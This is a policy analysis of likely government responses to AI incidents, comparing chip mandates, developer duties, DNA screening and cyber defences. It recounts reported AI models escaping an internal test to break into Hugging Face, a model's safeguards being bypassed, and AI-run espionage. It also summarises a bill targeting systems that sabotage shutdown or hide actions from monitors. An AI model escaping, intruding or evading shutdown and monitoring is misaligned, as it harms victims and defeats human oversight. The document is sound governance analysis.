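On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the recommendations that resulted from the California governor's September executive order. The state would set safety standards instead of leaving them to companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and use. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. None of the announced recommendations calls for a new feature in chips.

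*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations by 1 December. Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development. The bills could take effect immediately if the legislature passed them in a special session. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to call one, and he has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law".

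California went from an executive order to draft bills in under eleven weeks, but by early December, five months after the Hugging Face break-in, no new shutdown duty had taken effect. Supporters of the argument are right that governments can order or draft model-level rules in weeks, though passing them takes longer. A disaster with many deaths would probably speed up the process, and the legislature would already have bills to work from.

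Legislators can also copy each other's laws. New York enacted its first version of the RAISE Act in 2025, then repealed and replaced it before it took effect, according to a bill on the New York State Senate's website. The replacement repeats parts of SB 53 almost word for word, including a passage about developers "taking due care" in proportion to the risks. A state that wanted to act quickly after an incident could also copy existing text, which would fit Kingdon's account of solutions that exist before the problem they are used to address.

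The federal government can act against a specific developer without a new law. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be removed from the federal supply chain, and four days later he formally removed it under a 2018 law. A federal appeals court upheld the decision, although LawAI thinks the court misread the statute. This was a contract dispute rather than a response to an incident, but it shows how quickly an administration can find a legal tool when it knows which company it wants to act against. In June, the government cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model. Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that this decision caused panic among AI thinkers abroad.

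Chip mandates would be slower than rules on models and developers. This is a strong argument against relying on use control after an incident, but a weaker one against tracking, which might need only a firmware update.

### Who wants these rules

Some safety groups already campaign for duties on developers. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored California's SB 53 from outside the legislature. The law also drew on principles from a report by Bommasani and colleagues, which Newsom had requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed the kill-switch bill. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose what they are doing and outsiders can check it.

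This approach has support beyond the safety movement. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. According to SB 53, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that makes companies do what they have already promised is much easier to pass than one that makes them redesign a product. The same coalition might not support shutdown orders or limits on self-improvement, which could cost developers far more.

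In New York, Attorney General Letitia James set up a unit in November to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had already said that the state could go further and require a kill switch (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

Britain wants to take a similar approach internationally. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

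- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The announcement does not mention chips, and the duties it describes are for developers. The detailed standards will come from Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates models. The announcement mentions data centres only in connection with a separate cybersecurity bill, which would require operators to protect themselves against attacks and report serious ones within 24 hours. The last guardrail could in theory justify tracking chips, since a government might want to keep computing power from hostile groups and could use chip controls to help it "step in".

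The compact is still only a proposal. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, so other countries could delay British rules as well as the compact. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. This is a problem for model-level rules in general, because developers who are required to keep their models under control may not know how to do it.

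### When the developer has lost control

Rules on developers work only while the developer still controls the model. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model that someone has downloaded, a stolen copy, or a copy that an agent has made of itself on other machines. In these cases the government could blame the developer, but nobody could stop the harm, so chip mandates would become more attractive.

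Developers can still do a lot before a model is stolen. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, and LawAI wants them to report any theft immediately. Good security might prevent the incident, but it can't help after the model has been stolen.

Compute thresholds could also miss capable models as training becomes more efficient. LawAI expects that developers will soon be able to build models more capable than today's best with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10²⁵ in 2028 and fall below the 10²⁶ threshold. In SB 53, the California legislature wrote that models from smaller companies may eventually pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be necessary. The state must review its definitions every year, starting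 in 2027, but changing the threshold would still require a new law.

Supporters of model-level rules reply that the law can also bind the companies that run models for other people. Someone who steals a large model needs a lot of computing power to use it, and may have to rent it from a cloud provider. A law could require providers to check who their customers are, keep records and cut off a customer when a government orders them to. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers were using.

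Congress could also extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. LawAI argues that the act should explicitly cover developers and deployers who recklessly let their AI agents break into other people's systems. A deployer is a company that uses a model, even if someone else built it. This change would give a hospital software company, for example, a reason to supervise an agent it had bought or downloaded.

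Duties on cloud providers would cover many of the cases that developer duties miss, and they would not require new chips. They would not reach a provider in a country that refuses to cooperate, a group that owns its computers, or a model small enough to run on a few machines. A provider may also be unable to tell a stolen model from a legitimate one without examining its customers' work, which raises the same privacy problem as workload reporting.

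The main argument for chip mandates is that large models need a lot of hardware, but cloud rules rely on the same fact. The disagreement is then about whether a government can trust data centre owners to identify their customers and obey shutdown orders. It can probably trust a large American provider, which has a business to lose. If the owner is unknown and abroad, the government would need to know where the chips are, and a tracking rule could help.

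## The case that an incident would bring neither

Arguments that a serious incident would bring chip mandates or model-level rules assume that governments would respond by regulating AI. Governments may instead do very little, or they may regulate or fund something else, such as DNA suppliers or hospital networks. They may also try to regulate AI but end up with a weak law or none, because companies object and politicians fear falling behind China.

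### Warning shots and COVID-19

An AI "warning shot" is an event that does limited harm or none but shows that something much worse could happen. Many people who worry about AI hope that one would persuade governments to act. Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, argued from the response to COVID-19 that this hope was misplaced.

In early 2021 Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged people concerned about catastrophic risks to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI policy. One goal was a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, in order to study it. By 2022, Soares wrote, the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing", even though this should have been an easy case. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and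 cost trillions of dollars. Governments often funded the research themselves, and Soares attributed the push for it to about half a dozen researchers who found it interesting. AI, by contrast, has enormous economic interests behind it, and the argument for expecting an AI catastrophe is more abstract.

Soares had some sympathy for the reply that advisers who understand these risks will become more senior and influential, but thought that anyone relying on it must explain why those advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

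Several readers thought Soares drew too much from one example. One pointed to strong government action after the September 11 attacks, before the Y2K computer bug, and in the Nunn-Lugar programme, which secured weapons in the former Soviet Union. This reader expected the response to depend on how sudden the harm is, whether it threatens decision-makers personally and whether they already have options. Another reader had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic and found that policy easy to influence. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought the only viable counterargument was that governments can be good at a hard task and bad at an easier one. He thought this left some hope, perhaps 10%, that they would behave sensibly about AI.

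Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied that controlling advanced AI is harder than anything governments have managed before, so matching their response to Y2K would not be enough. That standard is much higher than the one that matters here, because a chip-tracking law passed by Congress would count as a chip mandate even if it did almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Bensinger also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, who accepted that a narrow supply chain might make AI chips easier to control, much as scarce uranium and difficult centrifuges helped a few great powers limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But he argued that AI differs because nuclear weapons did not make their owners rich, and better software could not make them many times more powerful on the same hardware.

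Another reader asked whether Soares would be more hopeful if a government restricted gain-of-function research within a year. Almost four years later, in July 2026, the White House issued a policy that restricts dangerous gain-of-function research and some research abroad (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue" (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). "Approximately nothing" is therefore no longer true of the United States, but the policy is far from a global ban, and it came more than six years after the pandemic began.

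Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, treats COVID-19 as a precedent for drastic action on AI. Both readings can be right, because governments took extreme measures against the pandemic but did much less to prevent the next one. In the United States, for example, $30 billion for pandemic preparedness was dropped from President Biden's Build Back Better bill. Soares's evidence therefore counts more heavily against chip tracking, which mostly helps with later incidents, than against an emergency measure such as an order to shut down a dangerous model.

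People may also disagree about whether a near miss was a warning at all. A comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who argued after Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in 2023 that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If nobody got hurt, people who already feared AI will see a warning, while others will see a minor bug that the company can fix. *Preparing for a warning shot* is more optimistic, arguing that warning shots now look likelier than early writers on AI safety assumed, but it also argues that hardly anyone is planning for them, especially the ambiguous ones. Gwern's argument does not apply to an attack that kills thousands of people, although officials might still disagree about how much AI had contributed.

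### Screening DNA orders

After a biological attack, a government might decide that the best way to prevent another is to stop attackers from obtaining DNA. Scientists order synthetic DNA online or print it on a benchtop machine in their laboratory. In gene-synthesis screening, the supplier checks who the customer is and compares the order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Vaccine researchers need some of the same sequences, so when an order matches, the supplier also has to judge whether the customer has a good reason for it.

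*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American policy on screening synthetic DNA orders as developing through a series of "reactive steps". In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and a few years later companies began to screen orders voluntarily. A 2024 federal framework made screening a condition of federal research funding. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House published it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

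Under the new policy described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a university laboratory with a federal grant must buy genes from a certified supplier. The supplier verifies the customer and runs every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) through a screener. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tests the screeners and maintains the list of worrying sequences. A screener reports flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. The supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve and keeps its records for at least eight years. New benchtop DNA synthesisers must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, apart from limited offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

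The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and covers only people and organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, gives other criticisms. Kevin Esvelt of MIT fears that terrorists could get around the 50-nucleotide minimum by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, which are closely analogous to the installed base of AI chips. NIST may also lack the money to do its part. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who work for a group that funds screening, warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may already make many current screening methods inadequate.

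Congress could extend gene-synthesis screening to everyone. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in the Senate in January, would have the Commerce Department require gene-synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers. A House bill, H.R. 10197, introduced on 31 August, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and the next Congress to pass the result early in its term, with rules within a year.

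Unlike chip tracking, these bills have support from the companies they would regulate. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June calling for compulsory screening, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies may sincerely want better biosecurity, but the bills also suit them because the new duties would fall on someone else. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry support, bipartisan security concerns and earlier biosecurity incidents among the reasons for the policy's momentum, but sees gridlock in Congress as an obstacle.

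A biological attack could break that gridlock, and in Kingdon's terms, mandatory DNA screening is a ready solution. It would fit best if the attackers had bought DNA from a supplier that did not screen, and would be a less obvious remedy if they had used a pathogen from nature or a hospital laboratory. Congress could also regulate AI developers after passing a screening law. The bills are good evidence that DNA suppliers would be among the first targets for regulation after a biological attack, but weak evidence that governments would not regulate AI too.

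### Defending networks

Governments could instead respond to a cyberattack by repairing the systems that the attackers broke into. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report, Egan, Michaels and Withers expect many of the most important responses to AI risks to lie outside AI. They give the example of stronger defences for critical infrastructure, such as power and banking.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw within days. In 2024 it gave them two days to disconnect a remote-access product after the manufacturer disclosed a serious vulnerability. CISA has no such power over private hospitals. If an AI agent disabled hospital networks, CISA could publish a fix and urge hospitals to install it, but somebody else would have to pay for the work or make it compulsory.

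The response to an incident may even reduce regulation. A White House task force on AI has recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report cyber vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The reasoning is that victims hide attacks if they expect punishment, which leaves everyone else unprepared. But the task force has also discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

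### How prepared the government is

Egan and colleagues argue that the US government needs to know what new AI systems can do, to change policy quickly, and to contain an incident once it starts. In November 2025 they found serious gaps in all three.

The government depended on developers to volunteer information. Lawyers had reportedly advised one developer not to work with officials on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, was getting $10–20 million a year, and the report recommended $59.2 million.

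New federal rules usually take two or three years, but Congress can act much faster in an emergency. It negotiated and passed the CARES Act, its main COVID-19 relief law, in slightly over a week. The president also has emergency powers, but the International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies only to threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad. The Commerce Department has relied on it for a proposed rule that would require cloud companies to verify foreign customers. A president could probably use it against a foreign group that rented American chips for an attack, but not against an American company whose AI agent had escaped.

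The report proposed a full-time AI Security Review Board to learn from incidents, with the power to compel companies to hand over information. An earlier board that investigated cyberattacks had no such power. It completed only three major investigations, one of which took almost a year, before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

The government has since adopted parts of this advice. The report called for a permanent interagency group on AI and national security. The White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days, until mid-February, to work (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has also commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biology and the control of models. But it is a temporary group of advisers, and CISA, which has a central role in the CNAS plan, has been absent from public discussion of it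 (Geller 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). A law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats had lapsed when CNAS published its report and is now back in force, but it will expire again in December 2026.

Officials still learn about many incidents late. Reuters notes that OpenAI and other companies often took weeks or months to disclose their agents' escapes in 2026, and sometimes disclosed them only after independent researchers had found them. The same account of the task force's November meeting mentions no review board. Poor preparation could lead to inaction, since officials may spend months working out what happened. Egan and colleagues instead fear a public backlash and sweeping restrictions like those that followed the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

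### China and industry opposition

The argument from competition with China is that a binding rule slows American companies and raises their costs while their Chinese competitors carry on. If AI determines which country is richer and militarily stronger, a delay of a few months could seem more dangerous than another incident. Vice President Vance made a similar case against heavy regulation in Paris in February 2025, warning that it could end up "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". An attack might even strengthen this argument by showing how powerful AI had become and making officials want better systems for defence.

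Industry also has reasons to resist a mandate. According to Egan and colleagues, the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and private companies owned almost 94% of that. A mandate for all AI chips would therefore affect some of the richest companies in the country. Semiconductor companies already object to chip tracking, the mildest form of mandate.

Opponents of a bill can get most of what they want without defeating it. They can ask for higher thresholds, smaller fines, or voluntary commitments in place of legal duties. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, for example, California settled for the milder SB 53. But SB 53 is still a binding law, so the example is better evidence for a prediction of weak rules than for a prediction of none.

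Egan and colleagues argue that competition with China is a reason for some regulation. In July 2025 China announced a World AI Cooperation Organization to set global standards, and they worry that other countries will follow China's rules if the United States has none. They also think foreign customers will trust American AI more if the government can show that it is managing the risks. They cite aviation as a precedent. Congress ended federal control of airline fares and routes in 1978 but kept the safety regulator, and the industry grew.

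Fear of China is a much weaker argument against tracking exported chips than against a rule covering all chips. If that fear prevails after an incident, export tracking is the chip mandate most likely to survive.

An agreement with China would remove part of the problem, but both countries would have to accept limits on their own AI industries. Disasters can lead rivals to cooperate, as when the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a convention on assistance in nuclear emergencies after Chernobyl, but agreeing to help after an accident is a much smaller concession.

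### How to tell which prediction is right

| Prediction | First month | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments do little | Experts dispute what happened; leaders promise inquiries | Inquiries finish, but Congress drops or shrinks what they recommend | Nobody has significant new legal duties |
| Governments act outside AI | Agencies order urgent patches or extra checks on DNA orders; Congress debates emergency money | Congress passes a law on DNA screening or network security | DNA suppliers or infrastructure operators have new duties, but AI developers and chip companies do not |
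| China and industry opposition weaken AI rules | Legislators propose strict AI bills; opponents warn about China | Committees stall the bills or make the duties voluntary | Any AI law has high thresholds and small penalties; export tracking may be an exception |

The first month after an incident will be the least informative, because almost any government will promise an inquiry and try to repair the damage. By the end of the first year, the history of any AI bills should be more useful. If nobody with power has seriously proposed a binding AI rule, Soares's pessimism looks right. If strict bills were introduced but lost their main provisions in committee, opposition is the better explanation for the lack of strict rules.

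A strong duty on AI developers or a requirement for all new chips would count against all three predictions if it took effect by the third year and carried serious penalties. Such a duty would still count against the second prediction if a DNA screening law passed alongside it. Inaction after three years would be harder to interpret, because restrictions can come later. Three years after COVID-19 began, the United States had not yet imposed the restrictions on gain-of-function research that it adopted in 2026.

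## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

Five incidents between September 2025 and October 2026 drew a response from officials. All were far smaller than a biological attack or a long blackout, but the responses show whom officials blamed, which powers they used first and whether they considered measures on chips. The table covers roughly the first 90 days after each incident became public, long enough for hearings, emergency orders and draft bills but too short for most laws.

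| Incident | Harm | Model | Who took the blame | Official response | Chip measures in that response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Intruders got into a handful of about 30 targets | Claude | China | Letters to companies; a House hearing | Two members objected to chip sales to China |
| Mass shooting in Canada, February 2026 | Eight people killed; AI's part unclear | ChatGPT | The shooter, and OpenAI for not warning police | The AI minister summoned OpenAI | None |
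| Bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | None reported | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Export controls on both models, lifted the same month | None |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Breach of part of one company's systems | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI | Kill-switch bills in Congress; an executive order in California | None |
| Actions on real websites, reported October 2026 | Minimal, according to Anthropic | Claude models | Anthropic | A complaint from Philadelphia police | None by early December |

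### The espionage campaign and chip sales to China

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its Claude models. Two months later, its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress the details in December. The group had used Claude and existing attack methods against about 30 foreign governments and global companies, and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80–90% of the work, which Anthropic compared to a team of ten with one human manager. It also invented results, including credentials that did not exist, so the operators had to keep checking its work.

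Thirteen days after the disclosure, Republican leaders of the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic, Google and a quantum security company to testify. In their announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), they blamed China and said that the attackers had succeeded despite the provider's strong safeguards. In its letter to Anthropic, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) credited the company with a "central role" in detecting and disrupting the activity. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, wanted the United States to use AI in its own cyber defences. The announcement also listed two cybersecurity bills that the House had passed in November, but both had left committee before anyone other than Anthropic, its partners and the victims was likely to know about the campaign.

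The story also changed as politicians retold it. The announcement described an attack "against the U.S. company", although nobody had broken into Anthropic. At the hearing on 17 December, Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, called it the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". Birkland's later work gives reason to expect such changes.

President Trump had just agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's newest. According to the transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Magaziner wanted the government to withhold the chips at least until it had "some way of verifying" that China would not use them to attack the United States. Shri Thanedar, a Democrat from Michigan, also called the sales shocking.

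Neither Thanedar nor Magaziner proposed a chip mandate. Thanedar objected to the sale itself. Magaziner's condition comes closer to a mandate, because verifying what a chip is used for would probably require much better workload reporting than anyone has built.

A chip mandate for exports would not have helped in this case, because the attackers, Graham testified, had used an American model on American infrastructure. He credited this partly to export controls, saying that China lacked the chips to train a model as good as Claude, so the group had to use Claude, and Anthropic could see what it was doing. He warned that if Chinese developers got enough advanced chips, they could train equally capable models without the safeguards, and American companies "won't see the attacks coming". Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has a commercial reason to want them short of chips, but Michael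 Coates, a security investor who also testified, shared the concern.

Magaziner also asked what regulation would ensure that commercial AI products had adequate guardrails. Google's witness answered by describing the company's own security framework. Graham wanted the government to test models for dangerous abilities and share more threat intelligence with developers, and industry to give defenders better tools. Most of the Republicans who spoke early in the hearing focused on defence and information sharing.

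The H200 decision stood, and in January 2026 the administration added the conditions on sales to China that Alexander described, none of which required a feature in the chips. In the three months after the disclosure, American policy allowed more advanced chips to go to China, which Anthropic had blamed for the attack. Trade policy was already moving in that direction, and a few successful intrusions were not enough to change it.

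### A shooting in Canada

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *The Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier because of violent content, and that employees had discussed telling the police but decided against it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa, and the company agreed to change its rules for contacting the police.

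This was by far the deadliest of the five incidents, but also the one in which AI's role is hardest to establish. The government's main complaint was that OpenAI did not pass on what it knew, and the complaint would have been much the same if the shooter had written the messages on a social media platform. A chip that reported its location or counted its operations would have revealed nothing about one customer's messages. A rule about when developers must warn the police fits the case much better than a chip mandate, and OpenAI could change its practice without a new law.

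### Export controls on a model

In June the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, an Anthropic model for general use. Without those safeguards, the model could find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. Nobody had reported an attack using the bypass. The Commerce Department nevertheless placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

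American export law can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The June controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Later that month the department lifted the controls and Anthropic restored access to the models.

The Commerce Department also controls exports of AI chips, so it could have responded with new conditions on chip sales. These would not have affected a model already running in American data centres, whereas one company could switch that model off. The June controls are therefore the best evidence in these five cases that officials facing a dangerous closed model will act on the model first. They are weaker evidence that officials will write lasting rules, since the controls applied to one company and ended within weeks.

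They also worried some members of Congress. A bipartisan group that included Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu asked the Commerce Secretary what analysis preceded the decision. According to Liccardo's congressional website, they also asked whether Anthropic's system could do things that other AI tools could not. If other models had the same abilities, cutting off one company's products would have achieved little.

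Chips did come up that month in a wider argument about Anthropic's models. Feith (2026) cited Mythos as a sign of both the risks and the opportunities of advanced AI, in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on export controls and competition with China. But this argument was about what the model could do and who should be allowed to buy chips, and was not a response to the bypass.

### Hugging Face and a bill that was already written

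In mid-July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the intruder was its own models, which had escaped from an internal test. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". The company promised stronger protections for future training and tests.

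Two days later Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), presents the bill as a remedy for the problems behind both the Hugging Face intrusion and the June controls, and describes those controls as an awkward use of export law.

The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors did not write the 15-page bill in the two days after it. They could have had the June controls in mind when they wrote it, but probably not OpenAI's escaped agents. This closely matches Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which proposals are often developed before the event that draws attention to them.

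The Chip Security Act was also available, but it did not suit an escape from an American company's own test.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The bill would apply to a company that operates an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, offers that system to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use would be exempt.

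The first test is harder to compare with California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations because it depends on prices. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, which at 10¹⁵ operations per second could produce at most 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. At $1 an hour, a developer could do twice as much computation before the bill applied.

The Department of Homeland Security, through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. CISA would consider the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do and how companies release the models' parameters. It could therefore make the law much broader or narrower without new legislation.

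CISA would also have 90 days to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop its system from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

CISA would also have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. A full shutdown could itself do harm. If hospitals used the same model to manage patient records, switching it off to stop a rogue agent might disrupt hospitals the agent had not reached.

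The timetable looks very optimistic by the usual pace of federal rule-making. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security Committee, said in a statement submitted to the December hearing that CISA had lost hundreds of employees in 2025. The bill also gives CISA 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies might have to follow the compulsory rules for three months before those standards appear.

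**Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a covered incident had occurred. There are four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
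- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

In the hospital example, the Secretary would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary might then order the developer to suspend the agent or shut down the model behind it. The developer would have to comply as soon as practicable, keep the model's parameters and activity records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would check compliance, possibly by inspecting the site, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

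The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The developer could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days.

The bill sets much lower thresholds than California's SB 53, since its last category requires no harm at all. Some misuse would also qualify. If a terrorist used a model to kill 10 people, the government could argue that the incident counted because the developer had not intended it, although the clause seems to have been written for autonomous systems.

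A company that broke the rules could owe up to $2 million for each day of the violation, or up to $20 million a day if it defied an emergency order. The smallest covered business would earn $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, so a $20 million fine would be nearly 15 times the revenue it made by leaving the system on. The government would consider how serious the violation was and whether the company had disclosed it. A minor violation would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days.

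The bill does not require chips to have any particular feature, and it places no duties on chip designers or data centre owners in those roles. A cloud company could be covered if it offered someone else's model as a service and earned enough from it, but a company that only rented out chips probably would not be. The closest the bill comes to regulating hardware is its suggestion that CISA consider requiring developers to be able to reduce the computing power a system receives, which they could do with the software that already assigns work to their machines. All of the bill's rules apply at the model level, even though the phrase "kill switch" also describes the strongest kind of chip mandate.

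### Whether it would have covered the incidents behind it

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the intrusion began inside a test. One of the models was also unreleased, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

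The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, as something done in a controlled environment, and that a model loose in another company's network is no longer in one. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was still part of its test. The revenue rule causes another difficulty, because GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale in July 2026 and could not have earned $500 million in 2025. The bill would cover it only if officials counted revenue from OpenAI's earlier GPT models as revenue from the same system, or if CISA changed the definition.

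The June case fits even less well. The Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 do something dangerous, but there were no reports of a sabotaged shutdown, hidden activity or large-scale harm. An emergency order also requires that an incident has already occurred, and the Commerce Department was acting to prevent one. The bill would have required Anthropic to be able to suspend Fable 5, which it evidently already could, but probably would not have given Homeland Security the power to order the suspension.

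Better drafting could fix most of this. Congress could delete the testing exception or allow orders when there is a credible risk of an incident, a phrase already used elsewhere in the bill. The mismatch supports the prediction that legislators will adopt a measure someone has already written, even if it poorly fits the incident that made it popular.

### What has happened to the bills

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu had argued for it in an August interview, reproduced in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), saying that advanced closed models were already hacking other companies without authorisation. In November he said Congress could pass the bill in the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress in January. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, the bill will expire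 and he will have to reintroduce it.

Lieu's chances should improve in January, when Democrats take control of the House. On 18 November they elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, Broadband Breakfast reports. His office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. But the organisations his office lists as supporters are all advocacy groups, not AI companies.

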